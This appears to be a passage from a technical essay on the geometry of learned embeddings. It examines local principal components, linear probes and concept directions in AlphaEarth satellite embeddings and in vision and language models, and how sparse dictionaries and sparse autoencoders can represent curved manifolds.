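Rahman and colleagues report the angle between "adjacent" probes, but do not say alongside that result whether they mean adjacent on the map or in the embedding. The distinction matters because distance on the map is a poor predictor of distance in the embedding, especially when probes are far apart. If ten thousand probes were spread evenly over the sample area, they would be about 30 km apart.

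Rahman and colleagues fitted linear models to 100 neighbours at a time, and they say that these neighbours span roughly 25 to 50 km. A hundred grid points from one year cover a square about 25 km wide, so this description fits neighbours on the map. Their retrieval test, by contrast, uses the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding.

If local PCA also used neighbours on the map, it did not estimate tangent spaces in the usual sense. A 25 km square in the Rocky Mountains can include forest, bare rock, a lake and a town, whose vectors may be far apart. PCA would then find the main contrasts within that square. A neighbouring square without the lake could have different main contrasts, even if the embeddings of both lie on the same flat surface. This would also help explain the geographic pattern in the results, because neighbouring squares usually differ more in the mountains than on the plains.

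Neighbours in the embedding would be closer to what the theory requires, but the full sample contains each location up to seven times, once per year. If the search included all years together, a point's 100 nearest neighbours could come from as few as 15 locations, and the local components would then partly describe how places change from year to year. Rahman and colleagues report that their dimension estimates are stable when computed for each year separately, so the repeated locations are a greater concern for local PCA than for the dimension estimates.

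### How much turning comes from the sphere?

Even on the flattest possible surface on AlphaEarth's sphere, one principal angle equals the angle between the two vectors. In the Maine data, the mean cosine between a cultivated pixel and the average direction of all cultivated pixels is 0.81. This implies a mean cosine of about 0.65 between two random cultivated pixels, or a typical angle of about 49 degrees. The sphere's curvature could therefore add tens of degrees to the largest principal angle between places with different vectors. It would add only about 0.06 to the average squared sine of ten angles, and little to either measure for close neighbours in the embedding. Averaging to 1 km probably weakens the effect further, since it makes vectors more alike and can move them off the sphere.

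*From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* also tested whether the sphere's curvature matters for recognising cultivated land. Its researchers projected the Maine vectors onto the flat space that touches the sphere at their average direction, then trained four classifiers. Accuracy changed by at most 0.03 percentage points, which is good evidence that the sphere's curvature is unimportant for that task. The result has little bearing on the claim of Rahman and colleagues, because the projection keeps all 63 dimensions of the sphere's surface, and a ten-dimensional surface that twists within them would still twist afterwards. The cropland researchers likewise see no contradiction between the two findings. They add that one tangent space would not be adequate "for the manifold at large", but they rely on Rahman and colleagues for this and did not test it.

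### Processes at different scales

Rahman and colleagues offer another explanation for their results. Terrain and soil may dominate variation over short distances, while temperature and moisture dominate across a continent. The embeddings would then reflect a difference between scales that exists in the land itself. They argue that the practical consequence is the same whatever the cause.

But whether one global dictionary is enough depends on why the local and global components differ. A flat embedding space could have six axes, three for climate and three for terrain and soil. If climate differs greatly between regions but hardly at all within them, it determines the leading global components, while the vectors in every neighbourhood vary along the terrain and soil axes. The alignment between the local and global PC1 is then close to zero everywhere, but the same six axes describe both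 kinds of variation, and each axis keeps its meaning. The list would be inadequate only if it stopped after the first few components. On a surface that keeps bending into new dimensions, six axes would not be enough, and a much longer list might be necessary.

To help separate these cases, one could compare how much of each neighbourhood's variance is held by the first 10, 20 or 30 global components and by the same number of local components. The local components should be fitted to one half of the neighbours and the variance measured in the other half, since PCA always fits its own sample best. If 20 global components did nearly as well as 20 local ones, a short fixed list would describe local variation whether or not the surface was curved. The two components that Rahman and colleagues compared hold just 29% of the variance even in the whole sample.

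The paper's other evidence for the explanation about scale is mixed. As neighbourhoods grow, the dominant type of variation shifts from terrain and soil towards temperature and climate, which the explanation predicts. But with 100 neighbours, temperature coordinates already dominate at 36% of probes, ahead of vegetation (23%), hydrology (12%) and soil (10%).

These percentages also depend on the labels in the dimension dictionary. Rahman uses rank correlation to assign 26 of the 64 coordinates (41%) mainly to temperature. If the percentages use these labels, picking a coordinate at random at each probe would make temperature "dominant" slightly more often than the study found. Rahman also labels the coordinates using random forests, which assign more of them to urban land, hydrology and terrain. Using those labels would change the percentages.

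### Which dictionary the evidence concerns

The measurements are evidence against using the leading one or two global components to describe variation within a neighbourhood. We should not expect a short move from a typical point in the sample to change the vector mainly along the moisture and vegetation axis. This holds whether the cause is curvature, clustering or a difference in scale.

The geometry alone does not refute the dimension dictionary, because a coordinate can vary a lot in one region and little in another and still mean the same thing in both. One could test this directly by checking whether A57, for example, still tracks precipitation among places within each region. Rahman and colleagues at one point call the dictionary "a useful but locally approximate description", which is milder than their statement that a global dictionary cannot describe local variation.

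Their regional profiles suggest some common structure. Coordinate A18, which Rahman links to evapotranspiration, is among the most important local coordinates in five of the six regions. If local directions had nothing in common, any one coordinate would be unlikely to recur this often, unless it varies more than the others everywhere.

There are other reasons to doubt that each coordinate has one meaning. Two of Rahman's three methods, rank correlation and random forests, agree on the main variable for only 11 of the 64 coordinates, and all three methods agree for none. *What on Earth is AlphaEarth?* finds that some coordinates mainly help to identify one type of land cover, while others help to identify many. Labels can also differ between places. The main vegetation coordinate is A48 in the US dictionary but A49 in *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*,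 which covers Moroccan farmland.

The results do not show how well a sparse dictionary would describe the local geometry. Young and Keshav mainly tested whether their atoms track known conditions such as fires and crops, not whether a few atoms can span the local directions around each point.

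## Whether a concept keeps the same direction everywhere

A concept such as "warmer" can keep the same direction even if the main direction of variation changes from place to place. In the earlier example of a flat sheet with a north–south streak in one neighbourhood and an east–west streak in another, PC1 turns by 90 degrees, but if temperature always increases towards the east, its direction is the same in both. A concept's direction can also change when the tangent plane doesn't. On the same sheet, distance from a central point increases towards the east on one side of that point and towards the west on the other. The tangent angles that Rahman and colleagues measured in AlphaEarth therefore don't show whether concepts keep their directions there, and the team tested that separately.

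### Probes and matched pairs

A linear probe is a formula that predicts a property y from a vector x as w · x + b. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples for which they know y, and the direction of w is the probe's direction. Ridge regression, the version that Rahman and colleagues used, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - w\cdot x_i - b\bigr)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

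where α sets the penalty on large weights.

Researchers can find a concept's direction without any prediction by taking matched pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as the same street with and without snow, and averaging the differences between their embeddings. Exact pairs are rare, so researchers often subtract the mean vector of examples without the concept from the mean vector of examples with it, as *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes for language models.

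The average difference between embeddings with and without a concept can point in a very different direction from the best linear probe for that concept. Suppose a concept always adds (1, 0) to an embedding, while unrelated content varies both coordinates with variance 1 and correlation 0.8. The average difference is (1, 0), but the best linear probe points along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away, because subtracting some of the second coordinate cancels unrelated variation in the first. In a region where the correlation is −0.8, the best probe points along (1, 0.8). The two probes are 77 degrees apart, even though the concept adds (1, 0) in both regions.

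In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) found the same discrepancy in trained image classifiers. They added known concepts to images, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared each image with and without the concept. In every convolutional layer of one network, the difference-of-means direction was closer to the true change than a linear classifier's weights were. The classifier separated the two groups of images better, which is what it was trained to do.

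The difference of means can also mislead. If a property is a fixed linear function w·x of the embedding x, a probe with enough data finds the same w everywhere. But the average difference between high and low examples points along Cw, where C is the local covariance matrix, so its direction can change from region to region even though w does not. A changing direction is easier to interpret if both methods show it.

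### The AlphaEarth probes

The formulas for elevation and precipitation mentioned earlier were two of six ridge probes that Rahman and colleagues fitted at three scales: the whole sample, five regions of the United States, and the 100 neighbours of each of 500 locations. The global probes all fitted well, with R² (the share of variance explained) ranging from 0.84 for precipitation to 0.98 for elevation. The cosines between local and global directions ranged from 0.14 for precipitation to 0.36 for elevation, with temperature at 0.21 and a vegetation index at 0.28, compared with 0.10 by chance.

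The local precipitation probes also fit well, with a median R² of 0.93. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that precipitation is easier to predict within a small area, where it varies little. They put more weight on the directions differing despite the good fit, which they call independent confirmation that the embedding surface is curved.

They also suggest another explanation, that the probes pick up relationships that hold only locally. Near a mountain range, for example, rainfall may follow elevation, while on a plain it may follow vegetation. A local probe can then predict rainfall from whichever feature varies with it in that area. The probe's direction would really change between areas, but the landscape would cause the change, and the embedding surface would not have to be curved.

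Neither reading is needed if the local probes are too noisy to reveal a direction. Each probe has 64 weights and a constant, all fitted to 100 points. Without a penalty, it would explain about 65% of the variance in pure noise (64/99) if scored on the same points. Rahman and colleagues do not say whether they held any points out.

### How much can noise turn a probe?

The noise is worst in directions along which the embeddings hardly vary. For normally distributed data and no penalty, the expected squared error of the weight along principal component j is

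$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(n-p-2)\,\lambda_j}$$

where σ² is the variance of the property that the embedding cannot explain, n is the number of points, p is the number of coordinates and λ_j is the variance of the embeddings along that component.

Suppose each neighbourhood has a variance of 1 in each of ten directions and 0.01 in each of the other 54. A property increases along one of the ten strong directions, the same one everywhere, and that direction explains 90% of the property's variance. A probe fitted to 100 points would have a cosine of only about 0.23 with the true direction, because the combined errors in the 54 weak directions would be much larger than the true weight. Two probes from separate neighbourhoods would have a cosine of about 0.05 with each other. Yet each would still explain about 70% of the variance at new points nearby, since errors in directions that hardly vary have little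 effect on predictions.

The variances in this example are invented, but real variances can also be uneven. In the Maine cropland data, the last 21 of 64 components together account for about 1% of the variance. A local fit can therefore be good even when its direction is nearly arbitrary, so a cosine between 0.14 and 0.36 is not by itself evidence that a concept's direction has changed.

A ridge penalty reduces the noise but can introduce a difference of its own. It multiplies the weight along component j by nλ_j/(nλ_j + α). Rahman and colleagues set α to 1. AlphaEarth's vectors have length at most 1, so the average variance per component is below 1/64, and with 100 points the penalty would shrink a component of average variance by more than a third and the weak ones almost to nothing. With a million points it would have practically no effect. The local probes would then lean towards the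 directions in which the neighbourhood varies most, while the global probe would not. (If the researchers first rescaled each coordinate to unit variance, the penalty would be light and noise would be the larger problem.)

Geographers face the same difficulty with geographically weighted regression, which fits a separate regression around each location. In controlled experiments with global models, Wheeler and Tiefelsdorf found that the local coefficients could be strongly related to one another even when the underlying variables were uncorrelated (*Multicollinearity and correlation among local regression coefficients in geographically weighted regression*, 2005). They advise caution in interpreting maps of local coefficients.

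A similar control would work for AlphaEarth. It would keep the real embeddings but replace precipitation with the global probe's prediction plus noise of a realistic size, an artificial property that has the same direction everywhere by construction. Refitting the local probes at the same 500 locations would show what cosine to expect when the direction is fixed. If that cosine were about 0.14, the precipitation result would not be evidence of rotation. If it were near 0.40, the earlier estimate for a fixed direction and a ten-dimensional tangent space, then precipitation's direction probably does vary between locations.

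More data would also help. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions from classifiers trained to separate examples of a concept from random examples. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed this on images, text and tabular data. A low cosine that rises steadily as the sample grows is probably mostly due to noise. For AlphaEarth, though, a larger sample on the same grid also covers more land.

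To test whether a label holds, one can check whether the global probe correctly predicts which of two nearby places is wetter. This is more direct than comparing angles, and the probe already gives a prediction for every place. If it predicts correctly, one fixed direction is good enough for this purpose, however different the local weights look.

### Vector arithmetic and retrieval

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether moving an embedding along a direction has the intended effect. In the simplest experiment, they started from a real location, shifted its embedding along the direction for a property such as precipitation, and looked up the nearest real embedding. A successful shift would lead to a wetter place that was otherwise similar. They first used the single global or local principal component most correlated with the property as the direction, and later used the probes.

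The global components were barely better than random directions at changing the target property. The local components were somewhat better, but they also changed other properties substantially. The probes fit well but were worse than the local components at changing the target property. A shift of one standard deviation changed it by about 0.007 standard deviations for the probes, compared with 0.073 for the local components.

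Rahman and colleagues attribute the probes' failure to curvature, arguing that a direction fitted to 100 neighbours does not generalise one step beyond them. But the length of the steps may explain part of the result. In the experiment with principal components, one "standard deviation" meant the local spread of the embeddings along the chosen direction, so a direction in which the neighbourhood hardly varied got a very short step. If the same rule applied to the probes, the noisy probe in the example above would get a step only a quarter as long as that of a strong component. If a step is shorter than half the distance to the nearest neighbour, the starting point is still the closest embedding. Repeating the experiment with steps of equal length would distinguish the effect of a bad direction from that of a short step.

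Two harder experiments also failed. To transfer a property from location B to location A, the researchers took the local components of A most correlated with the property and replaced their values with those from B. To test analogies, they took the difference between the embeddings of a dry place and a wet place with similar terrain and added it to the embedding of a third place. Neither method produced embeddings that matched the expected environmental profiles. The analogies still failed when the researchers first projected the difference onto the third place's tangent space.

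These failures seem to conflict with Google's documentation, which describes the embeddings as "designed to be linearly composable" and suitable for vector arithmetic. They are easier to reconcile with it if we distinguish averaging from extrapolation. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring pixels gives a point between existing embeddings. Adding a difference measured at one place to the embedding of another can give a point that matches no real landscape, even if the embeddings of both places lie on the same surface.

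Looking up similar places worked much better than arithmetic. At 10,000 locations, Rahman and colleagues took the ten nearest neighbours in the embedding and measured how much their environmental properties varied relative to the mean. This variation averaged 0.144 in the Great Plains, the most consistent region, and 0.218 in the Pacific Northwest, the least consistent. The neighbours may include the same place in other years, which would make the search easier. Still, it is unsurprising that retrieval works where arithmetic fails, because retrieval uses only distances between real embeddings and so doesn't require any direction to keep its meaning.

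The researchers then gave a language model access to retrieval and asked it 120 environmental questions. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.79 with all the tools and 3.03 with none. Removing only the tools that described the local geometry raised the average slightly, to 3.91. With a stronger language model and 36 questions, those tools raised the average from 3.78 to 3.85, a difference that Rahman and colleagues consider within the noise. So the local geometry tools had no clear overall benefit in this application.

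### Fragmented directions in vision models

Image models offer a cleaner test, because a researcher can choose images that show the same concept in unrelated ways. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested 46 vision encoders (models that turn images into embeddings) on ten families of concepts. For example, they asked whether the change from two to three has the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres.

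For each concept and type of image, they paired images with and without the change so that the total distance between paired embeddings was as small as possible. This gives approximate matched pairs, such as a "2" and a "3" in similar handwriting. If Δ_k is the difference for pair k, the direction-consistency score within image type S is

$$DC(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(\Delta_k,\ \bar v_{-k}\bigr)$$

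where v̄₋ₖ is the average of all the other differences. Leaving out pair k prevents it from agreeing with itself. For the score across two types, they averaged the cosine between the differences in one type and the average difference in the other. They compared each score with that of randomly chosen pairs and corrected the significance threshold for the number of comparisons.

| Change | Significant within an image type | Significant across two types |
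|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| Clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| Young → old | 100% | 94.6% |
| Dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| All ten concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% |

The percentages cover all 46 models. Sonthalia and colleagues call the pattern fragmented linearity, meaning that a model has a consistent direction for a concept within each type of image, but that direction is not always the same across types.

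The high scores within types mostly show that the model can tell the groups apart, because any two groups of embeddings with well-separated means produce differences that point roughly the same way. Matching the images does not change this, since the average difference is the same however they are paired. If the dirty kitchens in a dataset also happen to be darker, the "dirty" direction will include darkness. The scores across types are a better test, because an accidental difference like this is less likely to recur in photographs of swimming pools.

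A concept's direction can differ between types even when the scores across types are statistically significant. The score across two types roughly equals the score within the second type multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two average directions, so we can estimate the angle from the scores. In a version of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the finger direction scored 0.23 on digits, while the digits' own direction scored 0.66. The cosine is therefore about 0.35, which gives an angle of about 70 degrees. All 12 comparisons between types were significant for this model, but a direction learned from fingers would capture only part of the change in digits.

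Results for other models differ greatly. In a vision transformer trained to classify labelled images, 8 of the 12 comparisons for the change from two to three were indistinguishable from chance, and the same estimate gives a cosine of about 0.07 between the dot and finger directions. In SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, the estimated cosine between the dot and sphere directions is about 0.7.

Models with stronger directions within types also tended to share them more between types. The rank correlation between the two scores (Kendall's τ) was positive for all ten concepts, ranging from 0.38 to 0.89. Less noisy differences raise both scores, which accounts for some of this correlation. But the estimated angles also shrink from the supervised model to CLIP and SigLIP, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it. Sonthalia and colleagues also used directions from one type of image to classify images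 of another, which worked better in models with higher scores across types. They do not claim that stronger local directions cause the sharing.

Fragmentation therefore depends on both the model and the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that age and object identity transfer well because the visible evidence, such as wrinkles or the shape of a horse, stays much the same between types. Three dots and a handwritten "3" share no such evidence, so a model has to learn the connection, and some have done so at least partly.

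### Context in language models

In language models, a word's embedding also depends on the surrounding text. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt and in prompts about, for example, their sensory properties, and measured how each word's vector moved. The movements had a substantial shared direction. Their figures imply a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees between a word's movement and the average one, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions. The rest of the movement differed from word to word, and no single direction accounted for it. After PCA subtracted the average movement, the first principal component held only 7–15% of the remaining variance. These differences are not just noise, since concrete words strayed less from the average direction than abstract ones.

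The direction with the greatest effect on a model's output varies more between contexts. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) took 50 concepts in four language models and calculated which small change to an activation would most increase the probability of words related to each concept. For the same concept in different contexts, the best directions were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and in most of the models their cosine stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. Directions with a low cosine could still have similar effects, so they also tested each direction in another context, where it achieved at most 40% of the alignment of that context's own best direction. These results concern how later layers respond to a change, so a model could still store the concept along one fixed direction.

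Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose an account in which each concept's direction stays fixed. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more than d concepts must let some of their directions overlap. Moving along one concept's direction then also changes other concepts, and the outcome depends on the mix of concepts already in the input. An inconsistent effect therefore does not by itself show that a concept's direction has changed.

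A fixed direction can also change its meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe that separated true from false answers to general yes/no questions in Google's Gemma 3. They then replayed conversations in which an AI claimed to be conscious or described itself as a god. On questions about the conversation's topic, the probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. Scores for answers to general science questions stayed roughly the same, so testing the probe only on general questions would have missed the problem.

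## How a sparse dictionary represents a curved manifold

The argument that a global dictionary must fail rests on the assumption that its entries have to line up with the local directions everywhere. The three crossing lines were an exception because each line is flat and could have its own entries. A curved surface has no flat pieces, so a dictionary has to approximate it. How hard this is depends on how many entries can be combined to represent each vector and on whether the surface breaks up into simpler parts.

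### A circle built from atoms

Take the year on a circle of radius 1 again, and a dictionary of three atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees whose weights cannot be negative. Every date lies between two neighbouring atoms, and those two rebuild it exactly. For a date at angle t between the first two atoms, the weights are

$$z_1=\frac{\sin(120^\circ-t)}{\sin 120^\circ},\qquad z_2=\frac{\sin t}{\sin 120^\circ}$$

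At 60 degrees both weights are 1, and at 30 degrees they are 1.15 and 0.58.

If we approximate each date with a single atom, the best choice is the nearest atom, scaled to come as close to the date as possible. With N atoms evenly spaced on a circle of radius R, the largest angle between a date and its nearest atom is π/N, so the largest error is R sin(π/N).

A third rule lies between these two. Each date uses two neighbouring atoms, but their weights must sum to 1. The reconstruction then lies on the straight chord between the atoms, and the largest error is R(1 − cos(π/N)).

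| Rule for each date | Atoms for 10% error | Atoms for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| One atom, any non-negative weight | 32 | 315 |
| Two neighbouring atoms, weights summing to 1 | 7 | 23 |
| Two atoms, any non-negative weights | 3 (exact) | 3 (exact) |

Ten times the accuracy takes about ten times as many atoms with one atom per date, but only about three times as many with chords, because the chord error shrinks with the square of the spacing. The last rule is exact only because the circle lies in a plane.

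A plain SAE without bias terms cannot compute the three-atom codes. Each atom's weight follows a different linear formula on each side of the atom, but a ReLU encoder computes each weight with a single linear formula, cut off at zero. Four atoms, one in each direction along two perpendicular axes, solve the problem. Each date still uses at most two atoms, and the encoder only has to compute the date's two coordinates and their signs.

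### More dimensions

A vector can also encode several cyclic quantities at once, such as the date and the time of day, each with its own circle in its own plane. If one atom must represent a whole combination, the dictionary needs separate atoms for 1 January at noon, 1 January at one o'clock, and every other pairing. With N positions on each of d circles, the largest error relative to the vector's length is still sin(π/N), but the dictionary needs N^d atoms. Keeping the error within 10% takes 32 atoms for one circle, 1,024 for two and about 10¹⁵ for ten. A more efficient arrangement than a grid would save some atoms, but the count would still grow as (1/error)^d.

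The dictionary needs far fewer atoms if each circle can have its own. Ten circles then need 320 atoms for the same relative error, with ten active at a time. With four atoms per circle, 40 are enough for an exact reconstruction, with up to 20 active. So a ten-dimensional surface may need 40 atoms or a quadrillion, depending on whether it splits into separate parts and on how many atoms each vector may use. Rahman and colleagues measured a local dimension of about 10 in AlphaEarth, but that measurement does not distinguish these cases.

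### Local subsets of a fixed dictionary

A fixed dictionary can represent even a surface that does not split into parts, if each point uses a small local subset of the dictionary. Theory from well before the current interest in SAEs guarantees this.

Local coordinate coding generalises the chord rule. Yu, Zhang and Gong (2009), in *Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding*, represent a point x by weights γ_v(x) on a fixed set C of anchor points v. The weights sum to 1, which keeps the code the same if the origin moves. They prove that a compact m-dimensional manifold M has a suitable set of anchors with

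$$|C|\le (1+m)\,\mathcal N(h,M),\qquad \mathcal N(h,M)\le c\,h^{-m}$$

Here 𝒩(h, M) is the smallest number of points on the manifold needed for every part of it to lie within h of one of them, and c depends on the manifold. For a surface with well-defined curvature, the coding error, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using distant anchors, is at most a constant times √m h². An error of ε therefore allows a spacing of about √ε, and the number of anchors grows as ε^(−m/2), regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. Coding each point by its single nearest anchor is less efficient. *High Dimensional Nonlinear Learning using Local Coordinate Coding* (Yu and Zhang, 2009) classes that method as zero-order and its own as first-order, which is the difference between the first two rows of the table.

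Anchors can also carry information about a property that has no fixed direction. For a smooth function f, Yu and colleagues show that

$$f(x)\approx\sum_{v\in C}\gamma_v(x)\,f(v)$$

if x is close to its reconstruction and the anchors with large weights are nearby. To predict rainfall over a curved surface, one could store a rainfall value at each anchor and average the values near x. The prediction is linear in the code even if the direction of increasing rainfall turns from place to place in the embedding.

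A sparse code does not have to be local, though. Yu and colleagues tested this on a Swiss roll, using 128 anchors and 500 labelled points to learn a nonlinear function. With the same randomly chosen anchors, ordinary sparse coding had a root-mean-square error of 4.394 and local coding 0.499. Sparse coding had given weight to anchors far from the point being coded. When each method learned its own anchors, the error rose to 4.661 for sparse coding and fell to 0.201 for local coding. Standard SAE training rewards sparsity but has no term for nearness, so these guarantees do not automatically apply to it.

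Geometric multi-resolution analysis builds a local dictionary out of flat patches. Allard, Chen and Maggioni (2011), in *Multiscale Geometric Methods for Data Sets II*, divide the data into cells, divide those into smaller cells, and so on. In each cell, local PCA supplies a centre and d directions. A point's approximation at a given scale is its projection onto the flat patch of its cell, and the method stores the corrections needed to go from one scale to the next. For a smooth surface and small enough cells of width 2^(−j), they show that

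$$\text{error}\lesssim \kappa\,2^{-2j},\qquad \text{number of cells}\approx 2^{dj}$$

where κ measures curvature. Solving for the number of cells gives roughly (κ/ε)^(d/2), the same exponent as for local coordinate coding. Curvature therefore does not rule out a fixed dictionary but makes it longer, which is why one might expect it to predict an SAE's error from layer to layer.

The error fell at the predicted rate on three artificial two-dimensional surfaces in 50-dimensional space. On 6,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the corrections stopped shrinking beyond a certain scale. Allard and colleagues take this as a sign that the images do not lie on a smooth manifold.

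These bounds assume unlimited data. Maggioni, Minsker and Strawn (2014), in *Multiscale Dictionary Learning*, prove a finite-sample version that also tolerates a little noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, ε^(−(1+d/2)) sample points are enough to learn a dictionary of ε^(−d/2) atoms. With high probability, this dictionary rebuilds every point to within about ε from at most d + 1 atoms.

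Halving the error for a ten-dimensional surface would take about 32 times as many atoms and 64 times as many samples, so sometimes only a coarse dictionary may be practical. Each atom in a coarse dictionary belongs to one cell, so a label that fits the atom is not evidence about the rest of the surface.

### Sums of manifolds

In local coordinate coding and geometric multi-resolution analysis, each point lies on one manifold. A sentence can mention a day, a year and a temperature together, and a language model's activation may represent all three. Bhalla and colleagues therefore model an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

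$$x=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i),\qquad m_i\in\mathcal M_i,\qquad |S|\ll m$$

Each of the m concepts has its own manifold, and S is the small set of concepts present in the input. The point m_i gives the value of concept i, such as Thursday on a circle of days, and f_i maps that point into the activation space. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the mixture reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a case they can analyse exactly and do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

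Besides its intrinsic dimension d_i, each manifold has an embedding dimension k_i, the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. A circle has d_i = 1 and k_i = 2, while a helix has d_i = 1 and k_i = 3. If the manifolds' embedding dimensions add up to more than the dimension of the activation space, their subspaces must overlap, which is called superposition.

Landmarks like the anchors in local coordinate coding suit this model badly, because each landmark stands for a whole combination, such as a Thursday in 1987 at 30 degrees. Bhalla and colleagues consider two manifolds that lie in perpendicular subspaces, where the second stays at least δ from the origin. They prove that if landmarks cover the sum of the manifolds to within ε, every landmark is at least δ − ε from the first manifold. No subset of the landmarks can then represent the first concept separately from the second.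 SAE atoms can, because their contributions add and each concept can have its own group of atoms, as in the example with ten circles.

### Capture

An SAE captures a manifold, by Bhalla and colleagues' definition, if one fixed group of atoms S*, no larger than the manifold's embedding dimension, rebuilds every point on it:

$$\Bigl\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S^*}z_i(x)\,D_i\Bigr\rVert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x\in\mathcal M$$

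As a point moves along the manifold, the weights z_i change but the group stays the same.

Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions under which capture should occur. Suppose the manifold lies in a k-dimensional flat space and some k atoms of the dictionary span that space. Let μ be the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms. If

$$\mu<\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

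and the reconstruction error is at most λ, then an idealised sparse coding procedure captures the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

The proof compares the code with the ideal one, which uses only the k spanning atoms and reconstructs nearly the same vector. Because the atoms point in sufficiently different directions, the outside atoms cannot replace the spanning atoms, so their total weight must be small and removing them adds little error. The guarantee weakens as μ approaches the limit, because the bound on the outside weight has 1 − (2k − 1)μ in its denominator.

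The condition is mild for a circle, where μ must be below 1/3, but it tightens to 1/19 for a ten-dimensional flat space. A long dictionary cannot make its atoms arbitrarily different from one another. By a standard result, the Welch bound, c atoms in d dimensions have a coherence of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{c-d}{d\,(c-1)}}$$

For 1,024 atoms in AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, this is 0.12, so the theorem cannot guarantee capture of any manifold with an embedding dimension above 4, though capture could still occur.

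A second gap lies between the theorem and a trained SAE. A ReLU encoder computes all the weights in one step and cannot make them negative, unlike the idealised procedure, orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks atoms one at a time and can give them negative weights. Two atoms with non-negative weights can represent only points in the wedge between them, so a circle centred on the origin needs at least three atoms, one more than the definition allows. A bias can shift a circle into the wedge, but the same bias then applies to every input, including those without the concept. A realistic test of capture should therefore allow a few more than k atoms.

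### Shattering and dilution

When an SAE has more atoms than capture requires, different atoms can represent different parts of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling and distinguish two forms. In shattering, the atoms divide the manifold into patches with little overlap, and one or a few atoms are active at each point. In dilution, several atoms are active at each point, the active set changes gradually along the manifold, and no small group of atoms covers all of it.

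The dates of the year form a circle, which a dictionary could cover with 32 atoms. If each atom were active for about 11 days, the atoms would shatter the circle into short arcs with little overlap. If each were active for two months, about five would be active on any date, and the circle would be diluted across them.

| Regime | Size of the group | Active at one point | Relation between atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
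| Capture | About k | The whole group | Active together |
| Shattering | Much more than k | One or a few | Exclude one another |
| Dilution | Much more than k | A changing subset | Some active together, others exclusive |

All three can give a low reconstruction error, so that error alone does not reveal which one an SAE has learned.

### A test with known manifolds

To see which regime training produces, Bhalla and colleagues first built data from known manifolds. They made six versions of each of eight shapes, including circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips and helices, and placed each of the 48 manifolds in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a little noise. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms on two million such points, varying the number of active atoms, k, from 3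 to 25.

The capture score measured how well a manifold's contribution could be rebuilt using only a number of atoms equal to the manifold's embedding dimension. The score peaked near k = 4. With fewer active atoms, unrelated groups shared the pieces of a manifold. With more, redundant atoms became active at the same point and each atom was less specific.

Capture is probably incomplete even at the peak. The eight shapes have an average embedding dimension of about 2.6, so rebuilding four of them at once takes about ten atoms, even if weights can be negative. A budget of four leaves only one atom per manifold. The patterns of joint activity were clearest at a larger budget, around 8 to 16. The best sparsity therefore depends on the measure, but more generally, both too few and too many active atoms hurt capture.

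The benchmark is also probably less crowded than a language model. The embedding dimensions of all 48 manifolds add up to about 126, just below the 128 available. Random subspaces still overlap somewhat, but the benchmark does not reach superposition by Bhalla and colleagues' own criterion.

### Concept manifolds in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues studied activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta language model, where each activation has 4,096 coordinates. They filled templates such as "They are {age} years old" with different values and applied PCA to the resulting activations. Temperatures and ages formed lines, days of the week a circle, and years a helix. A few principal components described each shape well, so a short list of fixed axes can be enough for a single concept, even when its shape is curved.

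The SAEs did not find such short lists. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens of text, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. Most had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active atoms. They kept the 16 of the 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. When they repeated the capture test with increasing numbers of atoms, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of atoms passed each manifold's embedding dimension, then levelled off. They classify this pattern as dilution.

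The atoms for years are an example of dilution. Some responded to the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives another example from temperature. An atom labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the temperature line, and an atom for extreme heat is active at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither describes the scale from cold to hot.

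The templates make the manifolds easy to see because little else varies between the prompts. The SAEs, however, had to represent ordinary text, where some values are far more common than others and concepts appear in many combinations. The dilution is real for these concepts, but when an SAE uses more atoms than a template's manifold requires, some of the extra atoms may be fitting distinctions that matter in other text.

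### Regrouping the atoms

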